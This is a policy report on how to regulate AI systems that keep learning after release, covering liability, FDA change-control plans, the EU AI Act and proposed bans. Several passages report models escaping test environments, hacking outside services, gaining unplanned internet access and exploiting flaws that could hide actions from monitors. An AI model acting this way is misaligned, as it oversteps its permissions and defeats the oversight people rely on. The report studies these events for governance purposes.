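Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for market release in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it, and could learn how only by experimenting. Confining AI to a few institutions would delay such experiments. The loss would be greater for a system that keeps learning, because the experiments would also improve the system.

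The benefit of selling AI that keeps learning depends on what the learning adds. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) imagines saxophone students who each play once, after reading notes left by everyone before them. However good the notes are, no student will play well on the first attempt. Patel, a technology podcast host, thinks many jobs are like this, so an AI that can only write notes for its next session will never do them as well as a person. If he is right, customers would lose a good deal under a rule that allowed only storage-based learning, such as note-taking.

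Use also reveals faults that laboratory testing misses. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during validation it was partly flagging cases that doctors were already treating. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to have them.

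Narayanan and Kapoor use the sepsis tool to explain why cautious industries adopt AI slowly. The example does not help the case for release, because patients bore the consequences of the tool's error before it was found. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to limit such harm by giving a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. This is less protective when the system keeps learning, because it may have changed since it earned its good record. The record is still more informative than a single test, because a year of learning without getting worse is some evidence of how the system learns.

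A market with several suppliers also avoids dependence on one design. When many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them, as the writers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all with roughly the same training data, and expects them to become more different as they learn from different work. That variety would be an advantage over a single state-run system, but only if competing suppliers survive. A supplier that passes every lesson to all its customers would also leave them all open to the same attack.

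Another argument is that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan make it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders made these programs part of routine protection, and their deeper access to the systems they were testing helped. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI products, argues similarly in its cybersecurity action plan. It opposes confining advanced cyber capabilities to a few chosen organisations, but also rejects unrestricted release.

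Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of restrictions. Hospitals can patch their software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, whoever is behind an attack. Such defences suit learning systems particularly well because they work even if nobody knows how a system has changed. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far done little to build them.

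Regulators may also know too little to choose well. They have no record of similar events from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that rules can set categories too early. For example, a law that labels insurance a high-risk field covers both a program that makes decisions about customers and one that only reads scanned forms.

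Patel applies this worry to learning. Many proposed rules assume that someone can check a model between training and release, but a model that changes every day leaves no gap for that check. If governments want to evaluate models, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also suggests monitoring after release, but cautions that much depends on how developers implement continual learning. Patel's alternative would still restrict the market, since a company that failed an inspection would presumably have to change or withdraw its product.

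Kapoor and Narayanan also object to restrictions on principle. Their 2026 essay demands stronger justification for measures that act on predicted harm, bypass ordinary lawmaking or burden people who aren't directly responsible. A ban on selling a useful tool because criminals might misuse it burdens the wrong people. The objection has less force when a system has become harmful through its own learning, because there may be no criminal to pursue, only the company that built and operated the system.

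Both authors favour what this report calls market release for most systems, with ordinary regulation of risky uses. They support regulating the use of AI in fields such as medicine and want companies to report harmful incidents. They accept that temporarily restricting access might give defenders time to prepare, but they expect adversaries to match the restricted abilities within months.

### How learning from use changes competition

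These arguments assume that companies compete and that customers can leave. Patel expects learning from use to change both. The company with the best model attracts more users, who bring it more complicated work. Their feedback improves the model, which attracts still more users. A company that holds back a finished model gives up this experience. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel argues that if Mythos had been a continual learner, Anthropic would have given up four months of learning from deployment.

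Whether a delay would matter depends on how fast models improve with use. Suppose the delayed model would score 100 on some scale at release, a rival model would score 90, and each month of use adds r points. If the rival comes out four months earlier, it has 90 + 4r points when the better model arrives, so it has caught up if r is at least 2.5. If r is 0.5, it is still 8 points behind. There is no good estimate of r for a general-purpose model. Cursor reported gains of 2% to 3% for its coding agent, which suggests that r may be low, though those gains came from an early version of the method.

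The Mythos example also overstates how much is lost by waiting. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had given access to a small group of trusted partners, including banks and big technology companies, and added another 150 organisations in early June. A learning model would have gained experience from these customers before the public could use it.

Selling snapshots, which do not learn after release, would further reduce the experience lost by keeping continuously learning systems off the market. If customers agree, a company can record how they use each snapshot and train the next one on those records. This is slower than continuous learning, but the company can still use much of the experience.

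What a model learns from one customer also has to transfer to others before it can give the leader a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector and sometimes in each firm. Customers may refuse to share sensitive data, and in fields such as healthcare the law may forbid it. Self-driving cars also improved through use, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly driving could expand at each stage. A company may also lose some of what its model has learned when it changes models, since it can't simply copy weight changes from an old model into a larger successor.

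These limits make it less likely that one company's lead will keep growing, but they could also make it harder for customers to change supplier. Today, as Patel notes, a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once a system has spent months learning how a firm works, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one from scratch. The supplier could then charge much more. Privacy rules that stop lessons from passing between customers would keep the leading company from using them to improve its model, but could leave each company's customers more dependent on it.

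Patel expects suppliers to push for shared learning. They might subsidise customers who let the model train on their work, much as Google gives away search, and deny their best models to customers who refuse. Combining what separate copies have learned may be harder than updating each one, but he assumes that developers will eventually solve this.

Computing costs could favour large customers as well. Whenever a model generates text, the hardware reads its weights from memory, and one reading can serve many conversations. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, makes full use of the hardware only when it handles more than 2,400 streams of text at once. A large company could keep its own version that busy. An individual with a personal version might use the hardware over 100 times less efficiently. The loss of efficiency is smaller if what the model learns from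 each person fits into a small add-on to weights that everyone shares. If it doesn't fit, most individuals will probably share a model, and regulators will have fewer versions to examine.

Governments have dealt with comparable concentrations of power before. Ali notes in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that US states and Congress regulated prices when railways controlled 90% of coal transport. For cloud computing, where three companies hold about two-thirds of the market, he proposes interoperability requirements, rules against discrimination between customers and, if necessary, breaking up integrated businesses. For learning systems, interoperability might mean that customers have a right to move what a system has learned to another supplier. Moving plain-text notes would be fairly easy, but moving weight changes would probably be impossible because they are useless in a different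 model.

Market release need not lead to concentration, then. A race to release early seems more likely, because companies only have to believe that the experience is valuable. There is a precedent in social media, where TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations in their feeds. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces arguably failed to align social media companies' revenue with the public good. They contrast this with transport, where people can usually tell that a product has failed and its maker's reputation suffers at once. The harm done by social media is much harder to attribute, and researchers still dispute it. Harm from a system that changes gradually may be similarly hard to attribute.

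### Who pays for what a system learned

Market release relies on liability to make companies careful. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) examines how this might work, using an example from insurance. A developer builds a general model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the retrained model and unintentionally changes it, gradually, until it illegally discriminates against clients.

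The developer understood the model best. It could have limited what the model could learn from an agent, or repeated its discrimination tests after each update. But its precautions worked when it released the model, and it knew nothing about the agent's clients. If the model ran on the agent's computer, the developer may never have had access to the version that discriminated.

The software company knew the industry and its laws. It could have foreseen that a tool learning from an agent's decisions might pick up the agent's habits, and it could have compared results across its customers. But it may not have had the expertise to look for the problem in the weights. Its retraining might also have weakened the developer's precautions, and that would be hard to prove or disprove later.

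The agent caused the change and dealt with every client, but probably couldn't have detected the discrimination even by looking for it. Suppose the tool recommends cover for 80% of white applicants and 70% of equally qualified black applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, someone would need to compare about 290 applicants from each group. An agent who sees 20 from each group every month would need more than 14 months, and the tool would keep changing during that time. The software company has more data, but if each agent's copy learns separately, averaging the results from hundreds of different copies could hide one that discriminates.

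Wilf-Townsend leaves open which of the three should pay. He considers AI laboratories good targets for regulation today because they both understand advanced models and control what those models can do. His concern is that learning after release gives part of that control to users, who understand far less. He expects some regulators to respond by examining individual copies of a model, and others by regulating how developers allow their models to change.

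The second response seems more promising for systems that run on the developer's servers. A developer that chooses the learning method, operates the system and profits from its improvement still has much control, even though the agent supplies the examples. A developer that published a frozen model is harder to blame if somebody else added the learning.

A user who deliberately teaches a model to break the law should answer for the consequences. But the authorities may never find that user, or the user may be "judgment proof", which is the legal term for someone who can't pay damages. The threat of a lawsuit will not deter such a person. The victims may then sue the developer, and the court has to decide how far a company is responsible for selling a tool that others can corrupt.

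Companies can be judgment proof too, if the harm is large enough. A company can't pay more than it owns. If it has assets A and may cause harm H with probability p, the expected harm is pH, but the company's expected liability is only

p × min(H, A).

Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $20 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $10 million in expected liability, because it can pay at most $2 billion. A developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, up to the amount insurers can cover, but compensation cannot remedy mass death.

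Claimants also have to prove what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to restrictions in advance, but they list uncertainty about causation among its weaknesses, along with the risk that it discourages useful development. Learning adds to the uncertainty because the version that caused the harm may no longer exist when the case reaches court. A duty to keep snapshots and records of updates would help, and it would be compatible with market release because nobody would need permission to sell. But such records could threaten users' privacy, a risk Wilf-Townsend identifies in continuous monitoring of individual copies.

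### Voluntary restraint

Companies might also choose not to sell the most dangerous learners. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a plausible scenario in which they keep agents with unbounded, opaque updates mostly internal and give outside access only to trusted partners working on difficult research. Customers would get snapshots, regularly replaced by newer ones that the company had tested thoroughly. The scenario assumes that open-source developers do not create competitive pressure by releasing unbounded learners themselves, and that regulators do not press companies to avoid a large gap between the systems they use and the ones they sell. Even under these conditions, the essay leaves open how likely the scenario is.

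Commercial incentives may encourage some restraint. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series, argues that the first successful method may be hard to displace. If text-based memory arrives first, developers will build products around it and use the readable notes to find bugs, so a weight-based rival would have to be considerably better to replace it. Before selling a snapshot of a model that has been learning internally, companies would also want to check it for their own secrets.

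The condition about open-source developers may well not hold. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* itself predicts that they will release unbounded learners once continual learning is widespread, and the method behind Cursor's learning assistant is already public. If unbounded learners were much more capable than bounded ones, commercial developers would have a reason to release them too.

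As of December 2026, no company was known to be selling a general-purpose model that rewrote its own weights in everyday use, which fits the prediction so far. But this is weak evidence that companies are holding back, because the technique does not yet work reliably in large models. Cursor tests each release of its coding agent, as predicted, but its five-hour cycle leaves time only for automated checks, not the thorough evaluation that the prediction assumes.

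Companies did hold back other systems in 2026, for reasons unrelated to continual learning. Anthropic's limits on Mythos were one case. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause in August. OpenAI said stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

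In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

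The pauses show that a company will sometimes give up time and money when it sees a danger. But both pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to start again. It also writes its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the main document that sets out those rules. The new version may be better, but OpenAI could still weaken it later.

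Outsiders had difficulty checking the repairs. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified this.

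Keeping a model internal didn't prevent harm either. Axios describes the model that breached Hugging Face as unreleased, and the one that reached the internet in September was a research model. If companies keep unbounded learners to themselves, their customers may be safer, but these systems could still harm people who have never used them, and only the developer can follow how each system changes.

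In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord intended to add some outside scrutiny. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was also considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

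The accord gained deadlines after officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to have both an outside auditor and an internal team checking the safety of its models by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

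It is too early to judge the results. Having an auditor monitor a model over time could suit a learning system better than a single test before release, if the auditor can see each update. But none of the December milestones mentions learning after release. The planned controls focus on whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways, so they might miss a model that was becoming more sycophantic or less willing to refuse. Companies can also leave a voluntary accord or never join. Trajectory and Noeri, two start-ups whose products update customers' model weights, have not signed.

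## Approval rules for products that learn

Safety checks like those that are voluntary under the White House accord are already compulsory in some industries. A manufacturer must show that a diagnostic device or an airliner is safe before selling it, and must do so again if it later changes the product too much. Such rules are a middle option between market release and a ban. Unlike most proposals for governing AI, the US rules for medical devices and the European Union's AI Act explicitly address systems that keep learning after sale.

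### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. Manufacturers generally have to apply again before making a change that significantly affects safety or effectiveness, which is a heavy burden for makers of software that improves with each new batch of patient data. When the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem in April 2019, the AI devices it had authorised were generally "locked", meaning they did not adapt as doctors used them.

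The paper proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in their first application, in a document called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Two years later, the FDA set out the details for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it replaced with a new edition in August 2025. Once the agency has authorised a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

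Plans are optional, and the guidance is not binding. But if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, its device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

A plan has three parts. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains them using the example of an imaginary imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient.

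The first part describes the planned modifications. In this case, the manufacturer wants to retrain the system to detect cancers faster. The plan allows this as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to update the system, whether the updates will be automatic, and whether every device will receive the same update or each hospital will receive its own.

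The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the system, test it and release the new version. The developers must not see the test data during retraining. If a new version fails its test for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer has to record the failure and keep that version off the market.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, including their effects on the rest of the product. For example, the imaging system comes with a drug that makes tissue easier to see, so the manufacturer would have to consider whether faster detection affects how the drug works in practice.

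The FDA leaves the numbers to the manufacturer. Suppose the original system finds 90% of cancers, and the plan lets this fall by no more than three percentage points. The manufacturer tests a retrained version on n confirmed cancers, and the version finds a share p of them. Because p could be high by luck, the manufacturer subtracts an allowance for chance and releases the version only if

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) > 0.87.

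Because of the factor 1.645, a version whose true sensitivity is only 87% has at most about a 5% chance of passing. With 1,000 cancers, a version that finds 90% of them passes because the left side is 0.884, while one that finds 88% fails at 0.863. With only 200 cancers, even a version that finds 90% fails, at 0.865. A hospital that wanted its own version would need about 270 confirmed cancers before one that matched the original's performance could pass.

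In the FDA's example, the retrained system processes images 20% faster and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer then wants to adapt the system to a different dose of the drug. This change isn't in the plan and could affect safety, so it needs a new application.

The guidance also asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original is particularly important for a system that keeps learning. If manufacturers compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could each lower sensitivity by two percentage points and still pass, taking it from 90% to 70%. Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss to three points. This rule limits updates by their effect on patient results instead of by the number of weights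 they alter.

Frequent updates weaken this protection. If a manufacturer tests 20 versions that are all exactly at the 87% limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers who use a test set repeatedly also learn about it, and can tune the device to it without meaning to. The FDA asks them to explain how they will prevent this, how they will stop outsiders from corrupting the training data, and whether they can return devices to an earlier version.

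In another of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of an intensive-care monitor retrains it to detect patients' deterioration more reliably and finds that the new version can also predict deterioration before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before it can offer the monitor for that use.

### Whether any approved device learns by itself

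The current edition of the FDA's policy still allows plans for devices to update automatically and for updates specific to one site or patient, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The agency recommends limiting what automatic updates can change and encourages manufacturers to discuss such plans with it before applying.

It isn't clear whether anyone has received authorisation for a device of this kind. The examples in the 2024 guidance are all hypothetical. The manufacturer does the retraining in the examples of the imaging system, the intensive-care monitor and a program that recommends ventilator settings. According to a guide to the plans by IntuitionLabs, a vendor, expert opinion is that most AI devices are still locked and only a small fraction use a plan. A vendor's guide is weak evidence, but the statistics above suggest why manufacturers might prefer occasional updates.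 A device that changed every day would need a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses to test each version, and doctors would need to know which version they were using.

European medical law has been less accommodating. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government designates to assess products. *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI* (von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn) reports that the EU's medical device regulations have no specific provisions for systems that learn continuously. Notified bodies certify the software in a fixed state and review it again whenever retraining changes it substantially. The article dates from the negotiations over the AI Act, before that law added its own provisions on learning.

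Approving each product separately can also miss how one affects another. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, imagines a hospital with AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first supplier improves its system within an approved plan. The alarm system then receives estimates unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although its supplier has changed nothing.

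### Why aircraft software stays frozen

Aviation regulators have been even more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval, which excludes systems that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, and favours gaining experience with simpler cases first.

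Neither document is a permanent ban. Software that changed in flight would gradually stop matching the evidence used to approve it, and two aircraft of the same type could start to behave differently. An airline can still benefit from experience by sending flight data to the manufacturer, which can retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version as a fixed "snapshot", in this report's terms.

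This approach slows improvement. That seems acceptable in an aircraft, where a mistake may be impossible to undo, but it would be hard to justify for a program that suggests lines of code.

### The AI Act's exception for learning

The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment and education. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. For recruitment and most other listed purposes, the provider can do the assessment itself, so there is often no independent approval comparable to the FDA's.

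These rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments took effect in July, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Once the rules apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes over the provider's legal duties for the modified system.

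Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using the tool to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification. What the law requires is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool each year on the latest applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.

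Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it in the first conformity assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Schnurr confirms that this can cover learning from users or from a system's surroundings, as long as the changes stay within the original risk assessment. The recruitment tool could therefore keep learning from recruiters' decisions, but it could not start analysing video unless the provider had planned for that.

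The exception resembles the FDA's plan but gives providers more influence over the limits. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition may spare them a second assessment, and for recruitment tools no outside body has to agree to the definition. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and it can refuse a plan that goes further.

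Article 15(4) also requires providers to design high-risk systems that keep learning so as to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. For example, if the recruitment tool wrongly ranks graduates of a certain college low, the retailer hires few of them, and the tool receives little evidence that they would have done well. The next round of learning then strengthens the mistake. The provider might counter this by interviewing some low-ranked applicants at random and training the tool on the results.

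The duty requires providers to deal with feedback loops that bias a system's inputs, but it barely covers other ways learning can go wrong. A recruitment tool, for example, could get better at flattering managers without such a loop.

Small changes are another weak point, because a provider could make 20 updates that were each too minor to count as substantial and end up with a very different system. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic check of whether a series of updates adds up to a substantial modification. The FDA does roughly the same thing by comparing each version with the original. Schnurr also wants regulators to weigh the benefit of such checks against the extra work for companies.

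The EU's general guide to product rules also lets companies skip tests of anything a modification has not affected. That works well for a machine with a new motor but is risky for a neural network, because training on one task can alter behaviour on others, as the experiments with insecure code showed. A company that retrained the recruitment tool only on reading job histories would still have reason to repeat its tests for discrimination.

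### Products, ranges and processes

Regulators approve or supervise broadly three things: the product itself, the range of changes permitted to it, and the process for making those changes. Aviation authorities and European notified bodies assess a fixed product. The AI Act's exception adds the range of permitted changes, and the FDA's plan adds both the range and the process. Rules for the largest general-purpose models focus on the process alone.

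*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes rules of this last type. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign it to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The companies decide much of what these processes contain, and they don't need either state's approval for them.

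| Regime | What the rules cover | What happens when the system changes |
|---|---|---|
| European medical device regulations | A device in a fixed state | A notified body reviews substantial changes |
| Aviation guidance of 2024 | A frozen model | The manufacturer seeks approval for a new version |
| FDA change control plan | A device, a list of changes and a method for making them | Listed changes need no new application if they pass the agreed tests |
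| AI Act, high-risk systems | A system with a stated purpose and documented limits | Changes within the limits need no new assessment |
| EU code of practice, SB 53 and RAISE | The developer's own process for managing risk | The developer judges whether the change is large enough to report |

The FDA's combination of a range and a process gives the best protection for a product with a narrow job. Without a set process, the company may be left to decide how to prove that the system has stayed within the range. The range is also necessary, because otherwise the system could change in any way as long as the company followed its own procedure.

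Much of this protection depends on choosing the right measurements. A cancer detector can become slower to use, or encourage doctors to stop checking for cancer themselves, without losing any sensitivity. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will monitor performance in real use and how they will respond if new risks appear.

### The difficulty with general-purpose systems

Rules for medical devices could extend fairly easily to narrow learning systems such as Cursor's Tab, which suggests edits to programmers. Cursor could state that updates may change which edits Tab suggests and how often, but may not let it run commands. The company could also set a maximum rate of security flaws in suggested code and test each new version against that limit and against the original version. No existing rule requires this of Tab, and the risk probably doesn't justify the expense. Similar limits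 for Composer, Cursor's more powerful coding agent, would be harder to write because the agent can use so many tools.

Schnurr notes that general-purpose AI systems usually lack both the assessed version and the intended purpose against which the AI Act measures a substantial modification. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a chatbot as an assistant for all its staff. People in the personnel department first use it to summarise applications, and some then ask it to compare candidates. The use may have become high-risk without anyone deciding that it should.

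Agents make this harder because one with access to a company's systems might assess employees as a step in a larger task without being told to. The Act makes a company responsible when it changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Schnurr doubts that this rule suits a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

The FDA's intensive-care monitor is easier to control for a similar reason. Its new ability to predict deterioration matters little until the manufacturer tells doctors to rely on it, so the agency can control that ability by regulating what the manufacturer offers. By contrast, a chatbot that has learned to find software flaws will do so for any user who asks, whatever its maker advertises.

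Testing also becomes harder as the number of uses grows. Suppose a harmless update has a 95% chance of passing each test. It would pass all of three independent tests 86% of the time, but all of 100 only 0.6% of the time. A regulator that required updates to pass every test would then block almost all of them, while one that tolerated a few failures might let a dangerous update through. Larger test sets would help, but there is little time to run them when a system updates several times a day.

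Listing forbidden changes instead of permitted ones might be more practical. The developer could let the product learn from whatever users do, but would have to show that each version still refused certain requests, lacked certain dangerous abilities and did not differ too much from the original on a fixed set of tests. The developer would also keep earlier versions so that it could restore one. This extends the medical model to a case it was not written for. It would protect only against dangers that somebody had thought to list, and would need continued testing after release.

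The EU's code of practice partly addresses AI that keeps learning. Kwon and Casper report that developers of the models with the most serious risks, a category that depends partly on the computing used in training, must reassess a model when its abilities change materially. Access to new tools is one trigger. But the developer decides which changes are material, and could dismiss each small change from learning as too minor.

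Learning from use also blurs the line between testing and sale. A model like Composer, which Cursor trains on real user sessions, is in effect always both a product and an experiment. Developers often send some users' requests to an experimental version, or let selected customers try a new model early. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, the Act allows such tests under supervision, with safeguards such as a testing plan and participants' informed consent. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

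### Systems that never go on sale

Approval rules usually apply once a company sells a product or supplies it to others. A company can instead use a system only within its own organisation, which Kwon and Casper call internal deployment. The system still does real work, such as writing code or running experiments, often with fewer safeguards and wider access than the versions customers use.

Kwon and Casper address systems that change continuously, though they don't focus on continual learning. A laboratory can keep retraining an internal model on its own code and data, or split it into several versions that develop separately. An internal model has no customers who need a stable product, so there may be no release at which to test it. If companies keep their least restricted learners to themselves, as some writers expect, these are the systems that approval rules are most likely to miss.

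*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, adds that a dangerous model already exists by the time a laboratory tests it for release. Someone could steal it, or the laboratory could release it by accident. The article concludes that governments should decide before development which systems are too risky to build. Several incidents in 2026 happened during testing or training, not in products on sale.

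The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its exemption for scientific research is narrow. Its coverage of general-purpose models used internally is less certain. Kwon and Casper cite Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, to argue that the Act would usually cover an internal model once the company builds it into a working system. Schnurr notes that the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

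The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most serious large-scale dangers. The leading laboratories' strongest models would probably remain covered. But Kwon and Casper point out that the code of practice requires a detailed report on a model only when a company places it on the market. For a model used only internally, EU regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

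California and New York require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. Developers must also assess a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. New York also requires developers to register, so the state at least knows whom to supervise.

Kwon and Casper show how a learning system could undergo undisclosed changes between quarterly reports. A company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company has classified each change as immaterial and disclosed none of them. The next quarterly report contains only the company's summary, which the state cannot independently check.

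A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the bill defines deployment as releasing a system outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying systems that break the rules would not cover a system that the developer kept in its custody. Officials would also have to know which developer to ask, and they may have no reason to ask about a system with no outside users.

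## Banning high-risk learning systems

A ban can cover systems that companies use only internally, which approval rules miss, because a legislature can forbid building or running a system as well as selling it. Lawmakers and campaigners proposed several AI bans in 2025 and 2026. These mainly target superintelligence, usually defined as AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. None focuses on learning after release, so applying them to systems that keep learning is mostly an inference.

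### What a ban can forbid, and for how long

A legislature could ban selling a learning system, using it, training it, researching how to build it, or letting it update after release. These bans would have quite different effects on CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that learned more about breaking into computers while helping security researchers.

A ban on sale would keep CodeBot away from customers, but the developer could still run it internally. Unreleased models can also cause harm, as an OpenAI model did when it hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A ban on use would stop internal operation too. A ban on training would prevent anyone from building CodeBot. It would also stop existing copies from learning, because a weight-based learner trains while it works, but those copies could still run as frozen models. A ban on research could even cover the experiment by Fan and colleagues,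 who let a model edit its own weights but never put it to work for customers.

A ban on updating after release is narrower and the only ban aimed at continual learning itself. The developer could still build and sell CodeBot but would have to freeze it first, as aircraft manufacturers do with software that has learned from data.

Some bans are permanent, while others end on a stated condition. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, is conditional. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, construction of AI data centers would stop until Congress passed AI legislation that expressly ended the moratorium. Anyone can check whether Congress has done that. A condition such as "when the technology is safe" is harder to apply, because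 somebody has to judge whether it has been met. A legislature can repeal a permanent ban, but the people who want it lifted have to win a vote.

### Four proposals

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a Statement on Superintelligence. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement in a draft of the data-centre bill and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters.

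A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues say the treaty describes what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice.

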